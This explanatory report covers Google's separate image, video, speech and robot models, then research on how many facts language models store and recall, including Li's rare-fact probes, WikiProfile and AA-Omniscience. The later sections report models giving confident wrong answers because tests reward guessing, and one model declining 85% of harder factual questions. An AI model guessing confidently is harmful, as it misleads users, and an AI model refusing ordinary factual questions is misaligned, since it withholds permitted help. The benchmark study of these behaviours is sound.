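The Gemini app is one product, but it sends work to different models. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan, which starts at $99.99 a month in the United States, can use both Carbon and Omni 1.2 Flash in the app, so they might naturally think of "Gemini" as one system that writes, reasons and makes films.

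The separation is easier to see in Google's list of models for programmers, who have to choose one by name for every request. In October the list included Argon for hard problems, Nano Banana for images, Omni for video, Lyria for music, several models for speech, and Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google DeepMind also lists Genie, which generates interactive worlds.

Suppose a teacher wants a page of notes on how whales swim, a labelled diagram and a 15-second film. A program built on Google's models would have Argon write the notes, Nano Banana draw the diagram and Omni make the film. The models exchange only finished outputs, such as a paragraph or a picture, whereas in Rho-1's session everything stayed in one memory. Omni can use the diagram as a reference image, and Argon can check the finished film against the notes. But unless the teacher or the program writes "the tail goes up and down" into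 the request, the film depends on what Omni has learned about whales.

Google offers both arrangements for speech. It recommends one of its text-to-speech models for "voice agent cascades", chains in which one model turns the caller's speech into text, a second works out an answer and a third reads it aloud. The second model can be as strong as the developer likes, but it receives only a transcript, which usually leaves out a sarcastic tone or a hesitation. Google's Live models take in and produce sound directly. The default version responds without reasoning delays and another reasons more, so Google has two models even for live speech.

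The separate models are often closely related. Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2 from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model (Google DeepMind, 2026). The names programmers use for most Nano Banana models, such as gemini-3-pro-image, suggest that these were also built from general Gemini models. A specialist model made this way starts with a copy of the general model's knowledge, so the same facts are stored in several sets of weights.

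A model built from another goes out of date when the original is replaced. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 is dated 30 July, nine days after its card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the robot model was built from 3.6 Flash's predecessor. It would therefore lack anything Google first taught 3.6 Flash, unless Google added it separately. A single network would avoid this problem, which is a practical reason to merge the models even if the result were no more capable.

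### A passing stage or a lasting division

If the separate models are a temporary stage, driven by cost and safety, Google should be retiring them as Omni improves, and to some extent it is. In October, Google marked Veo 3.1 as a legacy model, set 22 October as its shutdown date for developers and told them to move to Omni. It had already shut down Imagen 4, an older image generator, and most of its remaining image models have Gemini names. But Google Cloud's *Google models*, a catalog from late October, still listed Veo 3.1 as available to businesses.

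Google DeepMind states in the Omni card that the model can change what people say in a video, and that the company is restricting this ability while it works out how to release it responsibly. The obvious worry is fake recordings of real people. This is the best evidence that some outputs are held back for safety, so the network may already be able to do other things that Omni does not offer.

Cost is a weaker explanation for keeping video out of Argon's network. A 15-second clip at 720p costs about $1.04, roughly 200 times as much as a 500-token answer from Argon, which costs about half a cent. That gap is a good reason to limit who can make videos, but a design with a separate generation stack would not have to run that stack when a user asks for text. The idle weights would still take up memory on expensive chips, so leaving them out would save money, but much less than the gap between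 the two prices.

The main evidence that specialization works better is that Google keeps building specialized models. Between the end of June and early October, Google DeepMind published or updated seven model cards for image, music, speech and robot models. It would have had little reason to do so much work on these models if it expected Omni to replace them all within months. Google also promotes Nano Banana for its text rendering, which it lists as a weakness of Omni. This suggests that a specialist still does better at that task, though Google has not published a direct comparison.

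A better universal model would not remove the need for some of the specialized models. People on a voice call will not wait while a large model thinks. On-Device, one of the robot models that Google updated in July, has to be small because it runs on the robot itself. Even if Google had a single network that held most of human knowledge and could express it in every modality, the company would probably still sell small, fast models for phones and robots. That would be consistent with the forecast, which does not require the universal model to be the only one in use.

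The case for a single system would be weaker if Google's best general model stayed text-only because adding other outputs made it worse. Argon and Carbon have stayed text-only, or at least there is no sign that they produce anything else, but the reason could be commercial. Google promotes both for work such as coding and cybersecurity, where few customers need video. Alibaba's comparisons suggest that adding sound as an input does little harm to performance, but they do not cover images and video as outputs.

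So far, Google's video and image generators are merging into the Gemini family, but there is no comparable sign of Omni and Gemini 4 becoming one model. Statements by Google's leaders suggest that the separation is a passing stage, but they were launch announcements, and Kavukcuoglu's "in time" has no date. A test like the one Alibaba ran for sound would be better evidence. Google could train two models of the same size, only one of them to generate video, and ask both the same questions. It has the computing power to run that test and may have done so privately.

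## How many facts fit in a model, measured with rare-fact questions

The facts have to fit into a finite number of weights, whether Google ends up with one network or keeps several. Researchers have measured that limit in two ways. Some train small models on invented data and count how much the models can store. Others ask finished models about obscure facts and compare the scores with the models' sizes.

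*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) took the second route with 201 models. For three years Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant startup Pine AI, and a few colleagues had asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by his university's Linux user group. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. Li wanted to know whether he could use questions like these to measure models.

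### Why a founding year takes nine bits

Li's argument starts from the difference between a skill and a fact. A model that has learned to multiply doesn't need to store every product, so a better training method can fit the same skill into fewer parameters. But a model can't work out from general knowledge that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, so it has to store the year.

We can put a price on that in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a town could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, nine halvings of the range are enough to pick out the right one:

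bits for a founding year = log₂(number of equally likely years) = log₂(525) ≈ 9

A model needs to store less if it can guess part of the answer. If it infers from "Maine" that the year probably lies between 1700 and 1900, 200 candidates are left, and storing the right one still takes 7.6 bits. Dividing the total bits in a set of facts by the number of bits one weight can hold gives the number of weights in the smallest model that could store them all.

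### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them using six "landmark" models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that none of them could answer. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark answered and a larger one missed.

| Tier | Example | Answer | First landmark to get it right |
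|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Oslo | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Edward Elgar | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 1066 | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 1980 | Qwen 3, 235 billion |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 1810 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 2006 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed |
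| 7 | Country where Tadekho Hill stands | Canada | None |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its attempts fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't hold. Li drew on Wikidata, a free database of facts, and the publication records of computer scientists for the harder tiers. A model has to name each scientist's research field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Its score is the average of its seven tier scores, with no penalty for wrong answers.

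### Bigger models know more, newer ones don't

Li fitted a line to 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line predicts a score of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for 1 trillion. Its R² is 0.91, so model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

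The slope depends partly on how Li sorted the questions. From the first landmark model to the fifth, the score rises four tiers, or 57 points, while size grows about 2,000-fold, or 3.3 tenfold steps. That is 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 he measured. The sorting doesn't guarantee that the other 88 models would land near the line, but most do. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the results were within a factor of two.

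His result about time doesn't depend on the ladder in the same way. Other researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", by which models' skill per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed this law, models of a fixed size would gain about 15 points a year on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, although only ten models had usable SimpleQA scores.

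Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan checked Li's first version in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The time result held when they controlled for the company and the model family, and when they dropped the landmark models. So a 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 reasons far better than one from 2023 but knows about as many obscure facts. This could reflect a hard limit on storage, or developers may have put little effort into teaching models obscure facts because few customers pay for them.

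Mixtures of experts let builders add storage with less computation per token. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the parameters active for each token explained 41%. Sturgeon and Chan point out that the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, which makes them look like a worse predictor than they are. The typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13% worse for active parameters than for total parameters.

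A controlled experiment supports Li on this point. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024; a different Li) trained mixtures of 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and storage capacity fell by a factor of 1.3. Adding experts can therefore let a model store more facts without a proportional increase in the computing needed for each answer, though all the weights must still be held in memory.

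### Two bits per weight, or 3.6

Allen-Zhu and Li also produced the most widely used figure for how much one weight can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and trained small language models on their biographies. Because they chose each detail at random from a known list, they could count the bits exactly:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
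| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Total | | about 47 |

The models stored about 2 bits per weight whatever their size or shape, so the facts about each person took up roughly 23 weights. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only knowledge a model could use to answer questions, not text it could merely recite.

The figure of 2 bits per weight is a best case, because the models saw each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. With 100 exposures, it fell to 1 bit. When the researchers mixed in seven times as much useless text, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures. When they marked the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, capacity fell only twofold. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

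Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by using random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. No part of a random string helps to predict the rest, so a model can do better than chance only by storing it. To measure how much the model had stored, the researchers subtracted from 704 the number of bits needed to encode each string with the model's help.

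As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.9 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, or some 35,000 strings. Models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights averaged about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other measurements differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a 2026 paper on when models stop memorizing and start to generalize, reran the random-string test on another family of small models and got 0.78 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and found a lower bound of up to 2 bits. The range of 2 to 3.6 bits is a reasonable guide to what good training can achieve, but it comes from models thousands of times smaller than the ones people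 use.

Real training text exceeds all of these capacities. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. In their experiments on web text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less of each passage and learned more of the patterns the passages share.

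### What a trillion weights could hold

Take a model with a trillion parameters, a size that open models have already passed:

1 trillion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 250 gigabytes

1 trillion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 450 gigabytes

The table compares this with some large collections. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated the word counts for Wikipedia and textbooks in early 2024. The sizes of the library and the video stock are made-up round numbers, with 80,000 words per book and 2 gigabytes per hour of compressed film. The text sizes are based on six characters per word and compression to a quarter of the original size.

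| Collection | Amount | Compressed size | Trillion-parameter models it would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 4.5 billion words | 7 GB | 2–3% of one |
| English textbooks, without overlap | up to 16 billion words | 24 GB | 5–10% of one |
| A library of 10 million books | 800 billion words | 1,200 GB | 3 to 5 |
| A million hours of video | | 2 million GB | 4,400 to 8,000 |

But a model doesn't have to keep the exact words. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that Wikipedia and the textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. If the library's books held the same amount per word, their facts would take up less than 70 gigabytes and fit comfortably in one model. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is a guess, and nobody has a comparable one for video. Most of a film's two gigabytes an hour records details like the position of every leaf, which no one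 would call knowledge, so the last row greatly overstates what a model would need to learn.

In theory, a trillion weights at 2 bits each could hold more than 200 billion founding years, far more than there are towns and museums to ask about. Yet a trillion-parameter model misses more than a quarter of the questions in Li's test. Part of the reason is that the same weights also have to store grammar, reasoning and everything else the model can do. Too little repetition is probably a bigger reason. Storing 2 bits per weight requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and a detail in an obscure book may appear in the training data only once.

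Li's results point the same way. For well-known places and institutions, those with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few mention when it opened. Models do better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' fame would suggest. They do worse than expected on the founding years of towns, which often appear in a single "History" section. Models seem to need repeated exposure to each fact, and the fame of its subject helps only a little.

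### All of Wikidata in a trillion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what a model needs to memorize a real database. They split facts into triples such as (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk) and trained models to produce the third part from the first two. Most of the facts came from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts on which it answered at least 95% correctly.

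Capacity grew in direct proportion to model size on both the company table and Wikidata. Extrapolating from the Wikidata results gives an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples. Language models usually see most of their training text only once, but the models in the company experiments could hardly memorize anything accurately with fewer than about 35 passes.

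The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had half a billion parameters. It is also more pessimistic than the 2-bit figure. A trillion parameters for 15 billion facts is 67 parameters per fact, which could hold 133 bits at 2 bits each, while a founding year needs only 9. The models would have stored more with more training passes, since capacity in the company experiments kept rising until about 1,000 passes. The trillion is therefore better read as the size needed to memorize Wikidata with a heavy but conceivable amount of training than as the smallest size that could hold it.

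Lu and colleagues also found that models waste space on facts they could derive. They trained models to give a company's registration number from its name, and its name from the number. Learning both directions for the same companies was as hard as learning one direction for one group of companies and the other direction for a second group. The same was true of the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them, even though the difference can be calculated from the longitudes. Closely related details, such as a company's type and the code for that type, did share storage. These results make it less likely that a model could save space on rare facts by storing a few and inferring the others.

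### Why equal gains need multiplied sizes

Capacity can grow in proportion to size while Li's scores grow only with the logarithm of size, because rare facts far outnumber common ones. Suppose there are a thousand facts that everybody writes about, ten thousand that specialists mention and a hundred thousand that appear in a few local records. If a test has the same number of questions from each group, learning all the facts in any one group adds the same amount to a model's score. But the second group takes ten times as much storage as the first, and the third takes ten times as much as the second. The 1/rank example had the same pattern.

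On Li's line, doubling a model's size adds just under 5 percentage points to its score. Going from a trillion parameters to 10 trillion would raise the score from 72% to 88%, and a perfect score would take nearly 60 trillion. The last figure is only illustrative, because the line was fitted to just two sizes of open model at a trillion parameters or more, and a perfect score would still cover only 1,400 questions.

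A test that doesn't use Li's ladder gives similar results. In *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. The checking service SourceVerify compared each reference with catalogs of real publications. Smith co-founded the service, so the other four researchers checked its work against human judgments. In that check, SourceVerify sometimes failed to confirm a real paper but never passed a fake one.

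They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for being real and on topic, and fitted a curve to 16 models that don't use experts, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The table shows what the formula gives for their most and least studied topics. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the models they fitted.

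| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 700 billion | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 7 trillion | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The gain from each tenfold increase in size varies, whereas on Li's straight line it is constant. On climate change, the first tenfold increase adds 0.34 and the last adds 0.10, because a model that already gets most references right has little room to improve. On the rare topic, the largest gains come later. Li's line may look straight because it averages several S-shaped curves, one for each tier, that rise at different sizes.

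The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 for quality on climate change but 0.43 on the rare topic, rural school dropout. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion, but either is at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

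Larger models gave references to less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years.

The formula explains only 60% of the variation, and models of the same size from different companies can differ by more than 0.2. The study covers only English-language references. Even so, its results match Li's findings that size matters most for rare material and that total rather than active parameters fit the trend in mixture-of-experts models.

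### Refusals and the error band

Li's method is much less reliable for estimating the size of a particular model than for showing the general trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, from which he estimates that it has the equivalent of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. His first version gave 9.7 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan found that his code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers shared a name. With both problems fixed, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion, and size explained about 82% of the variation in the open models' scores.

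Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the July revision, he removed 89 questions and the wrong-answer penalty that had caused the negative scores.

Removing the penalty leaves another problem, because a refusal then scores the same as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, that drop would mean Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller. More likely, Anthropic trained it to be more cautious, since it declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. A model can also fail to produce a fact it holds even when it doesn't refuse, so scores like these are a lower bound on what the weights contain.

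Guessing has the opposite effect, because lucky answers raise a model's score. The best models answered 22% to 28% of the seventh-tier questions correctly, and Li suspects that some of those answers were lucky. He also found nine questions in that tier that were too easy for it.

### How much room pictures and sound take

The questions in Li's test and the references in *Predictable Confabulations* are all text, so neither test measures whether a model knows what a nightingale sounds like. No published study appears to have counted how many facts, or bits, a universal model loses by using some of its capacity for images, sound and video.

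The nearest thing is an October study by Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They trained mixtures of experts with up to 8.3 billion parameters on varying blends of text, images and sound, in 268 experiments, and measured the loss on each modality. They then fitted a formula for how much of the model each one effectively has to itself:

effective parameters = total parameters × e^(c × share of training tokens from other modalities)

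The constant c differs by modality, and a negative value means sharing hurts performance. When a modality makes up 10% of the training tokens, text performs as if it had about 66% of the model's parameters, images 47% and sound 19%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the same weights can serve several modalities at once.

If text keeps 66% of the parameters at a 10% share of the mix, c is about −0.46. Text would then keep about 95% of the parameters at a 90% share, and about 77% at the 42% share used in the joint training of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. On Li's line, the drop to 77% would lower the score by less than 2 points. This conversion is rough, because Khandelwal and colleagues measured loss while Li measured facts, and Alibaba started from a finished language model. It suggests that the other modalities reduce the room for facts, but by far less than a tenfold cut in model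 size would.

Their formula has a separate term for whether data in one modality helps or hinders learning in another. Text and images hindered each other, images badly hindered sound, and sound had almost no effect on either. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found that text and images compete for capacity, and that giving each its own feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token individually, reduced the competition. Using separate feed-forward layers is a milder form of the split in Rho-1 and SenseNova-U1.

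*Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (2025), an older paper, found gains rather than losses when it compared Alibaba's Qwen2 language models with versions trained further on other modalities. Versions trained on images or video scored at least 2.5% higher on MMLU-Pro, and one that had processed 1.4 trillion multimodal tokens scored about 5% higher. A version trained on sound improved by only 0.4% on average across MMLU-Pro and an easier exam, perhaps because recorded speech mostly repeats what text already contains. But the extra training may have included plenty of text, and MMLU-Pro tests reasoning as well as knowledge.

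Video is the largest gap, because Khandelwal and colleagues left it out and a universal model would have to learn from it.

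## How many stored facts a model can recall, in WikiProfile and AA-Omniscience

When a model misses one of Li's rare-fact questions, its score doesn't show whether the fact is missing from its weights or is stored there but not recalled. A missing fact calls for a larger model or more training text, while recalling a stored one might take only a different question or some time to reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026), from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, separated the two cases for 13 models.

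### Testing whether a fact is there

The WikiProfile test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One illustrative fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model has stored such a fact, Calderon and colleagues show it the article's text, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. If the passage ends with "Oasis played their first gig at the", a model that has stored the fact should continue with the name of the club. Models are trained to continue text in this way, so this should make the fact easy to recall. A chatbot may continue the text in some other sensible way, so they also test a version that replaces the last sentence with a question. The model answers each version eight times, without reasoning first. If more than half of its gradable answers to either version are right, they count the fact as stored.

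To find out whether the model can recall the fact, they drop the passage and ask four short questions. Two are wordings of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and two are wordings of "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" The model has to pass all four. It takes them once without reasoning and once with it, which means that it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The results put each fact into one of five groups:

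| Group | Completes the passage | Passes the four questions at once | Passes them after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No | No |
| Stored but unreachable | Yes | No | No |
| Recalled directly | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recalled only after reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worked out or guessed | No | No | Yes |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the work of building the test. It picked candidate facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used Google Search to remove any with more than one answer. If any question about a fact failed, the fact was dropped. The researchers checked the rest by hand and discarded less than 2% of it. Each fact also has four multiple-choice questions, for a total of ten questions per fact.

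The 13 models came from Google and OpenAI and gave more than 4 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with its grades 98.2% of the time. This suggests the grading is reliable, but it doesn't rule out that a Google model chose facts that suit Google's models.

### Nearly everything stored, a quarter or more out of reach

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

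Small models more often lack the facts entirely. In Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. As the models grew, more of their errors involved facts they had stored but couldn't produce. In this family, size improved storage much more than recall.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show storage but all four questions to show recall. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any one of the six, independently of the others:

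stored = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

recalled = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

These figures look a lot like the real ones, although this imaginary model is no worse at answering questions than at completing passages. The true effect must be smaller, because real answers aren't independent. A model that can recall where Oasis first played will usually get both wordings right. There is also direct evidence that the gap is real. Even on the two questions that follow the order of the Wikipedia text, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

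Recall got much worse for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, out of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning, out of those stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

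About 5 in every 100 of the obscure facts were absent from the model, and another 16 were stored, but the model couldn't recall them even with reasoning. When the model gave a wrong answer about one of these pages, it had therefore usually stored the fact, though a user would naturally conclude that it had never learned it.

### Questions asked from the other end

The Wikipedia text in the example names Oasis first and the club second. The question "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" follows that order, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" reverses it. Models do worse on reversed questions, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts when asked in reverse, about 9 percentage points less than in the original order. A common explanation is that networks are trained to predict what comes next, so a sentence that names Oasis before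 the Boardwalk gives practice only in recalling the Boardwalk from Oasis. People similarly recall the next line of a song more easily than the previous one.

Calderon and colleagues found that the difficulty with reversed questions disappears when the questions are multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that models store the link in both directions and fail only at recall.

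But if the list includes Oasis, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it practiced, and check that the answer fits. A model that had stored only that direction could therefore pass the multiple-choice test too. This would agree with the experiments by Lu and colleagues, whose small models needed as much capacity to learn both directions of a fact as to learn two separate facts. Either way, the fact is in the weights, but a user who asks in the other direction may not be able to retrieve it.

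### How reasoning recovers a simple fact

Reasoning helps models recall facts, which is surprising because naming the club where a band first played doesn't take several steps of logic. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and by 12 points on questions in the original order, which cut the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

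Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that reasoning helps a model find a fact it has stored, rather than deduce it from other facts. Among the facts that models built for reasoning couldn't recall directly, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored ones and only 5% to 20% of the others. Reasoning could also produce more varied answers, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main cause in these models because reasoning made their answers more consistent, with more of the eight answers to the same question being right.

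The comparison is reasonable but inconclusive evidence. A model that hasn't stored where a band first played probably also knows less about the band, so it has less to deduce from. Calderon and colleagues concede that deduction would produce part of the same pattern. A model may also combine recall and deduction. For example, it could list the bands it associates with Manchester in the early 1990s and then check whether each one first played at the Boardwalk.

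The strongest models needed reasoning to recall 10% to 20% of the facts. A voice assistant that must reply at once would fail to recall many of them.

### Why rare-fact scores are so much lower

A model that stores 95% of WikiProfile's facts can still miss more than a quarter of Li's questions, because the two tests sample different facts. Every fact in WikiProfile comes from Wikipedia, and even Wikipedia's least visited pages belong to a source that developers value highly and many other websites copy. Calderon and colleagues describe WikiProfile's facts as relatively prominent and warn that their results may not hold for other sources. Li deliberately included facts too obscure for even his largest landmark models to recall.

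Another difference is that WikiProfile measures storage by giving the model about a hundred words of the original article, while Li's test gives it only a question. Models have probably stored some of the facts they miss in Li's test and would recall them if given a passage from the right web page.

They are unlikely to explain most of his results. If newer models had become much better at recalling rare facts they already stored, scores on his test would have risen over time for models of the same size, but they hardly changed. Scores did rise with the number of parameters, as did storage in the Gemma 3 family. The most likely explanation of the combined results is that the largest models have stored nearly all of what Wikipedia's articles contain, but a much smaller share of what appears only in local records and individual papers.

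### An expert quiz with a penalty for guessing

Professional knowledge lies somewhere between the two tests. A heating value in an engineering table is too obscure for most encyclopedia readers, but people in the trade look it up regularly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such facts that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team removed those that were too easy for leading models.

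Models answer without search or other tools, so the test measures parametric knowledge. Their instructions tell them to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model then sorts the answers into four kinds. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. These counts give the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among everything the model didn't get right, and two other scores:

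accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. In November 2025, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth out of 36 models, because only three had more right answers than wrong ones.

### Why models give confident wrong answers

Jackson and colleagues draw on an argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary tests teach models to guess. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right with its best answer. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, so guessing always pays. With the net score, the same guess earns

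0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points

and the model does better to decline. Guessing pays only above a 50% chance. Developers who tune their models to do well on tests without a penalty will therefore get models that answer everything.

In 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 16%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 26% for Haiku. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives a net score of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku was slightly more reliable even though it knew far less.

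Confident wrong answers also have causes other than incentives. Zucchet and colleagues saw them appear in small models at the same time as real knowledge, before any tuning for tests. WikiProfile suggests that failure to recall stored facts is another cause, since the strongest models made most of their errors on facts they had stored. Its instructions asked for only a short answer, and models left few questions unanswered. A model that has stored a fact but can't recall it may well give a similar answer instead, such as another club in the same city.

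### From 39% to 79% in a year

The table shows the leading scores, all per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of them, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning (tested November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (tested November 2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
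| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53 | 40 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026, new questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |

When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, while GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached a net score of 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's.

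On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its net score was 20 points higher because it gave roughly half as many wrong answers. At least on these questions, the newer model recalled few additional facts but was much better at declining to answer when it would have been wrong.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the lead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly to higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5. Based on the figures Artificial Analysis (2026) gave in September, it had 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so its net score stayed level. This would happen if the only change were that Fable 5.1 answered a few more questions, with an even chance of getting each one right.

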